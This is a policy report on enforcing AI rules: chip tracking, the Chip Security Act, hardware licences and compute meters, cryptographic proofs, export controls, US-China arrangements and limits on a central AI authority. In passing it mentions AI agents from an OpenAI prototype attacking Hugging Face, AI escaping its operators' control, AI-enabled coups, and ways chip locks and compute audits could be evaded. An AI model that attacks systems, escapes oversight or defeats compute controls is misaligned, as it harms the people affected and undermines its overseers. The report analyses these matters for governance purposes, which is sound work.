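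Checks of this kind are cheap by industry standards. Transformer cites an estimate that they would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year. Tavenner's interview describes a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which compared several ways to locate chips. Only physical inspections and timed signals were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

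According to the study, location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody knows how much smuggling they would deter. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Finding out which would still require investigators and help from foreign governments.

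Location checks would do even less about a race between American developers, because a chip in a Texas data centre would pass whether or not its owner tested its models. The checks could help an authority decide where to send inspectors by showing where the largest clusters are.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring companies to track chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced versions of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the administrative cost at about $12 million up to 2031.

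The committee's version of the bill might not put any new code into chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that inspections, company attestations or timed signals could all satisfy it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, quotes the bill's deadlines. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some form of security mechanism for exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms could take four years, two to assess them and two to impose them. Rehman also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced.

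In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The company already sells a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

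The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text House Republicans released on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The text borrows language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December.

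### Permits and meters

Nvidia has said that its chips contain no "kill switches" and that adding them would be a bad idea. Location checks work without a kill switch, but enforcing a licence through the chip requires one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed its licence. The basic idea is not new, since Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a licence.

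A regulator could use permits to stop a company too poor to pay a fine, or to slow developers down by rationing their computing power. But withholding a permit could also stop harmless work, because the same chips that train a dangerous model may also be running a hospital's software. Anyone who stole the means of issuing permits could threaten to shut down much of a country's computing.

A less drastic option is for chips to record how much work they do. Nvidia's H100 can already prove to a remote customer that it is genuine and running approved firmware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do. Inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched training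 runs the developer had declared.

Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough to detect an undeclared run. If the run uses 1 per cent of a company's chips and leaves a trace on each, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Large runs are also hard to fit on a few unrecorded chips. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed.

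The record would show how much computing power a company had used, but not what the company had learned from it. Safety research and capability research can look identical in such a record, so an authority would still need people who understood the projects to determine how a lab divides its computing power between them. A cap on computing power also would not necessarily slow a developer that was finding better methods.

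### Proof without disclosure

Developers say they withhold evidence from outsiders to protect trade secrets. Cryptography could let them prove some facts without revealing the rest. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes that before each major training run, developers make a cryptographic commitment to a plan that includes the model's design and the computing power to be used. The commitment hides the plan, but anyone who later sees the plan can check that the developer hasn't altered it.

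The developer would then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer could keep a model's design secret and still prove that the model stayed within its declared size. It could also prove that it used at least 20 per cent of its computing power for safety, while keeping the exact share and the total secret from its rivals.

However, if a company left a secret project out of its total, the proof would reach the wrong conclusion even though its mathematics was correct. Cryptographic proof therefore works best alongside trustworthy meters on the chips. Young concedes that a lab could still hide a project too small to detect.

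The technique is also far from ready for frontier training. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had computed an output correctly. Training a frontier model takes vastly more computation than producing an output. A proof that a model passed a test would also not show that the test was good.

### Promises that enforce themselves

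Young would also automate the punishment. Members of a consortium would share their model weights, and software would monitor whether each member kept to its declared plans. Within 72 hours of a verified breach, the offender would lose access to the shared models and some of its computing power, though a minor breach would bring only a warning. Ostrom found that lasting commons use small first penalties of this kind, which AI developers lack.

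The 72 hours begin only once somebody has verified the breach, which could take months. Young's model assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80 per cent of the time, but no audit of a frontier developer has shown that this is realistic. Sharing weights would also give more parties access to dangerous models. And if the members agreed to limit their pace, antitrust law would treat the agreement the same way whether people or software carried it out.

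Automatic penalties work on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The participants who confirm its transactions must each put down a deposit, and the software destroys part of it if they sign two contradictory statements. No judge is needed, because the two signatures alone prove the offence. AI developers could likewise lose a deposit for missing a deadline to file a report, but they could not write a program that recognised a careless safety test.

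A deposit solves one problem with fines, because the authority already holds the money and a company that goes bankrupt after losing the race still pays. But a start-up would have to raise the money at the beginning, when it could least afford to.

### What happened to copy protection

The entertainment industry has tried for decades to enforce limits on copying with code. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to install a chip that restricted copies of copies. Lessig thinks the law succeeded because only a few companies made the machines. But it did not cover ordinary computers, and people soon copied music on those instead.

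Sellers then added copy protection to the music and films themselves. Others wrote programs to get around it, and the internet let everyone benefit once one person succeeded. Congress responded in 1998 by banning tools made for this purpose, so the software meant to enforce copyright law now relied on another law to protect it.

That law was also used against people its drafters probably didn't have in mind. In 2001 the authorities arrested a Russian programmer at a Las Vegas conference because his employer had made software that unlocked electronic books. A maker of garage-door openers sued a competitor under the law and lost. In 2009 Apple stopped locking the songs it sold. Films and games still have copy protection, which makes casual copying harder but doesn't stop determined copiers.

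AI chips would have the same weakness, since people who control a device can often defeat its limits if they have enough time and money. Defeating the limits on many chips is much harder if each one must be unlocked separately. Suppose a flaw costs $50 million to find and unlocks 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each. That is $500 a chip, less than 2 per cent of the price. If each chip instead needed $5,000 of separate work, unlocking them all would cost $500 million.

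The comparison with films is too pessimistic in two ways. Once someone breaks the lock on a film, anyone can copy it, but a developer exceeding a computing limit would have to keep thousands of chips running illegally for months, in buildings that inspectors could visit. Frontier developers are also few and have far more to lose than someone copying a film at home. But they have more money and expertise too, and they can use their own models to look for flaws in the controls.

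### Who controls the code?

Somebody still has to choose the limit that goes into software or chips, make chip companies build it in, fix its flaws and revise it as the technology changes. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement at all. If a government writes and updates the code, developers still seem to need a central authority, with the added risk that it could impose its decisions instantly.

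Defenders of code can answer that people need less trust once the rule is in place. A developer that accepts a fixed limit no longer has to trust a regulator to hold its rivals to the same limit, because every chip applies it. This could matter a great deal in an assurance game, where each developer is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to.

Building a rule into software or chips works well if the rule is simple and rarely changes. But frontier AI changes every few months, so its rules would need frequent updates, and whoever can update the code must be trusted nearly as much as a regulator. Ethereum's users faced this problem in 2016, when a flaw in an investment fund's code let somebody take roughly $60 million. They had to decide whether to reverse the loss, though the code was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. Most of the network adopted new software that returned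 the money, while a minority refused because they thought the original code should stand.

Splitting control can reduce the danger. Suppose five institutions each hold a key and any three must agree to an update. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misusing its key, the chance that at least three do so is under 1 per cent. This calculation only holds if the institutions are independent, and a government that could command three of them would control all the chips.

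### One rule enforced in three ways

Suppose a rule bars frontier developers from releasing a model until outsiders have tested it. A legislature could require the test and let a regulator suspend any model released without it. A standards body could instead write the test and certify models that pass, relying on customers and insurers to insist on the certificate.

To enforce the rule by code, the tester would calculate a fingerprint of the model it had examined and sign it electronically. Chips in data centres would then run a model for public use only if its fingerprint carried a valid signature. iPhones already work similarly and normally run only apps with an approved signature. But even a small update changes a model's fingerprint, so every update would need a new test. If each test took 30 days, a developer that updated its model every week would have to wait 30 days to release each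 update. A person would have to decide which changes were too minor to need a new test, because the chip could not. Developers can also change what a model does without changing its fingerprint, by connecting it to new tools.

| | State enforcement | Technical standard | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Laws and fines can take years, but a suspension can take effect at once | International standards usually take about three years to write | Immediate once installed, but equipping enough chips could take years |
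| **Certainty** | Depends on detection and the regulator's resolve | Depends on whether buyers and insurers insist | High on equipped chips, until somebody defeats the lock |
| **Evasion** | Dispute what counts as a release, or leave the country | Ignore the standard, or hire a lenient tester | Use chips without the lock, or defeat it |
| **Adaptability** | Regulators can judge new cases, but laws change slowly | Committees revise slowly | Software is quick to update and hardware is not; neither can judge a new case |
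| **Appeal** | To a court | To the certifier, and sometimes to a court | None, unless the designers include an override |
| **Legitimacy** | Strong if an elected legislature chose the rule | Rests on expert consensus, in which companies have a large say | Depends on who ordered the code and whether they did so openly |
| **Dependence on a state** | Complete | Low for writing the test, high for binding unwilling companies | High at first, and again when the rule changes |

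State enforcement suits this rule best. A release is public, so anyone can see whether a new model has a certificate, and the regulator hardly needs a chip to check. A chip also cannot determine whether the test was thorough, which is the harder thing to establish. Code would add more if the rule also covered models that companies use only internally, like the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company can see when such a model starts running, but the chips could block it from loading, or at least report that it had loaded.

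## Where does the authority's reach end, and where should it?

A lock on American chips cannot stop a model that somebody trained abroad and gave away, and an American fine cannot deter a foreign developer that earns nothing in the United States. A national authority may still make AI safer, but how much safer depends on what happens outside its reach.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run it. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) shows how far Chinese open-weight models have spread in American business. The committees examined Airbnb, the food delivery platform DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs its own versions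 of Alibaba's Qwen models on American computers, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

An American authority could fine Airbnb for using an untested model. It has much less power over Alibaba, which would lose no sales if Airbnb stopped. The committees compare this to the case of Huawei, the Chinese company whose telephone equipment became so common in rural America that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is harder to find than a radio mast, because people can rename it, adapt it and build it into other products.

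*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That might protect those systems from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same models to attack them. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Neither the Seoul safety pledge, which Zhipu signed in 2024, nor the requirement that American companies get a licence to sell it technology prevented the release. The committees say that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

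In this case, holding back the American model gave the world about five months. That much time can still help a lot. If defenders with early access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, they will fix about two-thirds of the original flaws in that time. But an authority that counts on keeping a capability secret for good will probably fail.

The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American models would make companies less dependent on China, but, as with Chinese models, nobody could withdraw a dangerous one after its release. The committees, whose chairmen are both Republicans, have political reasons to focus on a model's origin, but its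 capabilities matter more to an authority concerned with misuse.

### Governments that exempt themselves

An authority may also lack power over some of the most dangerous work within its own territory. The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments want such exemptions because inspections could expose secrets, but the same companies often serve both military and commercial customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a law exempted defence projects, a developer could do its riskiest research under a military contract and use the results in its commercial models.

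Inspectors with security clearances could supervise military AI even if it is exempt from the ordinary regulator. Similarly, a separate government office closely supervises the US Navy's reactors, which do not need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident.

That might reassure Americans, but not China. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The treaty provided for no inspectors. A pact that let China examine OpenAI but not the Pentagon would leave China worried about a secret military programme, and the United States would have the same worry about the Chinese army.

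Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This restricts how armies use AI but not what they build, and neither side has explained how the other could check compliance.

### When one country slows down

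Restraint at home can drive customers, investors and researchers abroad, and work can move with them. Suppose an authority cuts dangerous work at home by 10 units and foreign developers respond by doing 4 units more. If the work is equally dangerous everywhere, the world is still 6 units better off. If each foreign unit is three times as dangerous, the extra work is equivalent to 12 units at home, and the restraint has made the world less safe. Restraint helps only if the share of work that moves abroad, multiplied by how many times as dangerous it is there, is less than 1.

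The share can even be negative, because a foreign government that is less afraid of losing has less reason to race, and foreign companies that copy the leader have less to copy when it slows down.

A lead gives a country time to slow down before anyone overtakes it. Suppose American developers are five months ahead of their Chinese rivals and halve their speed. The table shows how long the lead would last, with speeds given as fractions of the Americans' original speed.

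| What happens in China | Chinese speed | The lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Developers continue at full speed | 1 | 10 months |
| Half their progress comes from copying American models, so that half slows too | 0.75 | 20 months |
| They don't copy, but export controls slow their research by a quarter | 0.75 | 20 months |
| Half their progress comes from copying, and export controls slow the other half by a quarter | 0.625 | 40 months |

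The committees warn that China is no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They also conclude that much of its apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from American models. A shorter lead leaves less time for an American slowdown, but if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they could not continue at full speed during one.

### Chips and customers

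The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a rule to stop this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

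Some technology gets past export controls. In a second report, the House China committee alleges that China gets technology through smuggling networks and industrial-scale fraud (ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud*, 2026). Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. Export controls may therefore delay China now but reduce influence over it later, since a country that makes its own chips no longer needs foreign sellers.

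Access to customers is the other source of influence. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The threat of exclusion means little to a developer that gives its models away, but such developers may start charging. The committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Once Chinese developers earn money from American customers, an American authority can threaten that income.

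### A hotline and its silences

No authority stands above the United States and China, so their position resembles that of Hobbes's people before they had a sovereign. Their first arrangements on AI provide information, which is one of the jobs an authority would do.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent proposes an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York |
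| 25–26 September | After Xi's state visit, both governments announce a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 10 November | Bessent says the two sides also expect to exchange methods for testing models before release |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December | They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

The US and Chinese governments kept export controls out of their September talks on the alert system (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Neither side has promised to slow down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who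 would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hotline can still prevent a war over an accident. Suppose AI agents on American servers attack Chinese banks, and Beijing thinks the attack is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning in 80 per cent of accidents and a false warning in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. Beijing should then lower its estimate of the probability that the attack is deliberate from 50 to 20 per cent if a warning arrives, and raise it to 80 per cent if none does.

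So once a hotline exists, silence after an accident looks hostile, which could be dangerous when nobody in the country responsible has noticed the accident. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the hotline might have been silent for more than a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. To be safe, the two countries would also have to require their developers to watch for such incidents, and agree that a late warning is not an admission of guilt.

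### What China says it wants

China's official accounts put more weight on joint control of AI than Trump does. The state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the September agreement as covering risks and benefits. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said at Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

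China also wants a larger role in writing the rules. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders, and reports that Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries.

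The organisation may help poorer countries use AI, but it seems unlikely to restrain the race. Apart from China, none of the founders named in these accounts has a frontier developer, and the accounts mention no inspections or penalties.

Official statements are weak evidence of what a government will do, but they show what it would find awkward to refuse. A government that says AI must always remain under human control would struggle to justify rejecting a shared test of whether people can still control a model. It could more easily reject a deal that left American export controls in place. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so China would have to cooperate on safety while accepting a permanent disadvantage.

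### Trading knowledge for restraint

Nuclear arms control offers a possible model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides much of that help and inspects nuclear sites. About 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have done so.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, examines whether a leader in AI could make a similar bargain with a laggard. In its model, two states decide in each round whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Eventually a discovery is transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later round, and the loser is left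 worse off.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader no longer has to fear losing, and the laggard gets knowledge that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. Because only one state is experimenting, the expected number of accidents per round falls by half. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

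The leader could not just pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. If it paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. The laggard would expect this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

The size of the gap determines whether both sides accept. The table shows one of the draft's examples, in which the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4.

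| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Does the laggard want the deal? | Does the leader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it has a good chance of winning | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it will probably win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would go on researching. If they are worth less, a large lead prevents a race because the laggard either gives up or accepts a deal, but if they are worth too much, no lead is large enough to prevent one. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader with more to lose will make a deal to remove a more distant rival. In their draft, Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

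The model explains a weakness of cash payments, but the bargain would be hard to apply to the United States and China. The laggard would have to give up transformative AI for good, which neither government seems likely to do. The bargain also puts no limit on the leader's speed. And because a leader can only trade what the laggard can't take for itself, the United States has less to offer if Chinese developers can extract abilities from American models without permission. It could also offer chips, but its present policy is to withhold them.

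The IAEA's inspections are also a poor model for an AI agency. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. The system was meant to restrain all other countries, but an AI agency would most need to restrain the leaders in AI. The IAEA also can't punish a country that cheats. It reports the case to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty.

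### Trade as a penalty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included a penalty that didn't depend on the Security Council. It required members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and from 1990 barred them from importing CFCs from nonmembers. A fund later helped poorer members with their costs. Every country in the United Nations has now joined.

If a country gains 10 by ignoring a treaty but loses 1 in trade for every country that has joined, it will stay out when there are only five members and join once there are more than ten. Because the penalty grows with membership, it turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the hard part is recruiting the first ten members.

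A group of countries could refuse to buy AI services from, or sell chips to, any country that let its developers skip agreed tests. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a coalition that OpenAI proposed in September. That coalition could be a start, although OpenAI wanted each country to decide whether to make the standards binding.

The comparison with CFCs has limits. Industry soon found affordable substitutes for CFCs, so the gain from staying out was small. CFCs can also be detected in air samples, while a secret training run cannot. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and by the next year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Finally, the United States has already stopped selling its best chips to China, so it can no longer threaten to do so. It could only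 offer to resume sales, which would mean making export controls negotiable.

### The dangers of a strong authority

Developers' ability to move abroad undermines good national regulation, but it also gives companies a way to escape a regulator that treats them unfairly. Other countries can also show that a rule was unnecessary by doing without it. A world authority strong enough to stop every developer would remove both of these checks on bad regulation.

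Hobbes thought people should accept almost any sovereign to escape the war of all against all. John Locke replied in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that doing so was like avoiding polecats and foxes only "to be devoured by lions". An authority over AI could do harm in at least three ways even if it prevented every accident.

A central authority could favour some developers and punish others for reasons unrelated to safety. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California blocked the measure in March because it was probably retaliation, though the litigation continued. The government's threat would have been much stronger if it could also have refused to license Anthropic's models.

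A central authority could keep a bad rule for decades. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturbed people below. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so a quieter supersonic aircraft would have broken it too. It stood for more than fifty years before President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

The gravest danger is that the authority, or whoever controls it, would keep the most powerful AI for itself. Rulers have always needed willing soldiers and officials, whose refusal to obey has often stopped a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of those people. An authority that could halt every private developer while a government project continued would decide who had such AI, and if it had inspectors in every company, it would also know the companies'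 secrets.

### The case for a narrow remit

Putting one body in charge changes which mistakes are likely. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases a dangerous model. If one authority with the same error rate makes a single judgment for all five models, the chance is 10 per cent.

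Now suppose the models are safe and equally useful, and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own too dangerous to release. If they decide separately, the public loses the benefit only if all five make the same mistake, a 1 in 100,000 chance. If a single authority with the same error rate decides for them all, the chance is 1 in 10. The first figure is correct only if the developers' mistakes are independent, and real mistakes would not be entirely independent. But the comparison still suggests that an authority should decide for everyone only where one developer's mistake could do grave harm.

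The table lists five ways to limit an authority, and how each could go wrong.

| Limit | What it guards against | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold | Burdens on developers whose models pose no grave danger | A model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous |
| Safety only | Decisions about politics, prices or favoured companies | Officials describe other aims as safety |
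| Expiry dates | Bad rules that nobody repeals | A good rule lapses while legislators argue |
| Appeals to a court | Arbitrary orders | The court decides too late |
| Divided powers | One office that writes the rules, investigates and punishes | Each office waits for another to act |

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot write rules or punish airlines, so it can freely criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which does both. An AI authority could leave incident investigations to a similar body.

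The November rule on renting chips may be a good one, but it shows that a law giving a power to an expert agency does not guarantee that the agency will use its own judgment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

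### When narrow is too slow

One argument against giving the authority narrow powers is that AI incidents develop fast. The main part of the attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week. An authority that needed a court's permission to shut down the agents would have acted too late if the court had taken two weeks. In September, Amodei warned of a more capable swarm and estimated that it was 6 to 12 months away, which is less time than Congress usually needs to pass a law.

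Dividing power makes delay more likely, but it also protects strongly against abuse. Suppose three offices, deciding independently, must all approve an emergency order. If each has a 90 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that all three do is only about 73 per cent. But if each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive order, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1 per cent.

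A law can get most of both benefits by treating short orders differently from long ones. One office could be allowed to stop a model for 14 days, while any extension would require all three offices to agree. The authority would have a 90 per cent chance of acting in time, and an abusive order would usually end after two weeks. The first office must not be able to renew its own order, or it could stop a company indefinitely. A wrongful order would still hurt a company in a close race, so the government should have to compensate the company.

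Narrow definitions are a harder problem, because they may not cover the next danger. California's definition of an incident, for example, might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A law can reduce this problem by naming the harms it is meant to prevent, such as mass casualties or AI that escapes its operators' control, instead of the technologies that might cause them. But broader wording also lets officials apply the law to more things.

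An authority can be narrow because it covers few subjects or because its powers are weak. The fear of political abuse is mostly a reason to limit the subjects, while the speed of AI is mostly a reason for strong powers, at least for a short time. An authority that could halt a model within hours, but only to prevent a catastrophe and only for two weeks, would largely meet both concerns. It would still do nothing about a model that somebody had already published abroad.

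Expiry dates suit these emergency orders better than basic duties such as testing. If an order lapses by mistake while the danger remains, the authority can replace it the same day. But if a testing law lapses, developers may race for months before a divided legislature restores it. Legislators should therefore review such a law regularly but keep it in force until they repeal it.

If legislators wait for a disaster before deciding how far the authority's powers should reach, they will probably create a worse authority, and may vote for an unlimited emergency power instead of the limited one they could create now. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of its most disputed powers had expiry dates, but Congress renewed them repeatedly.
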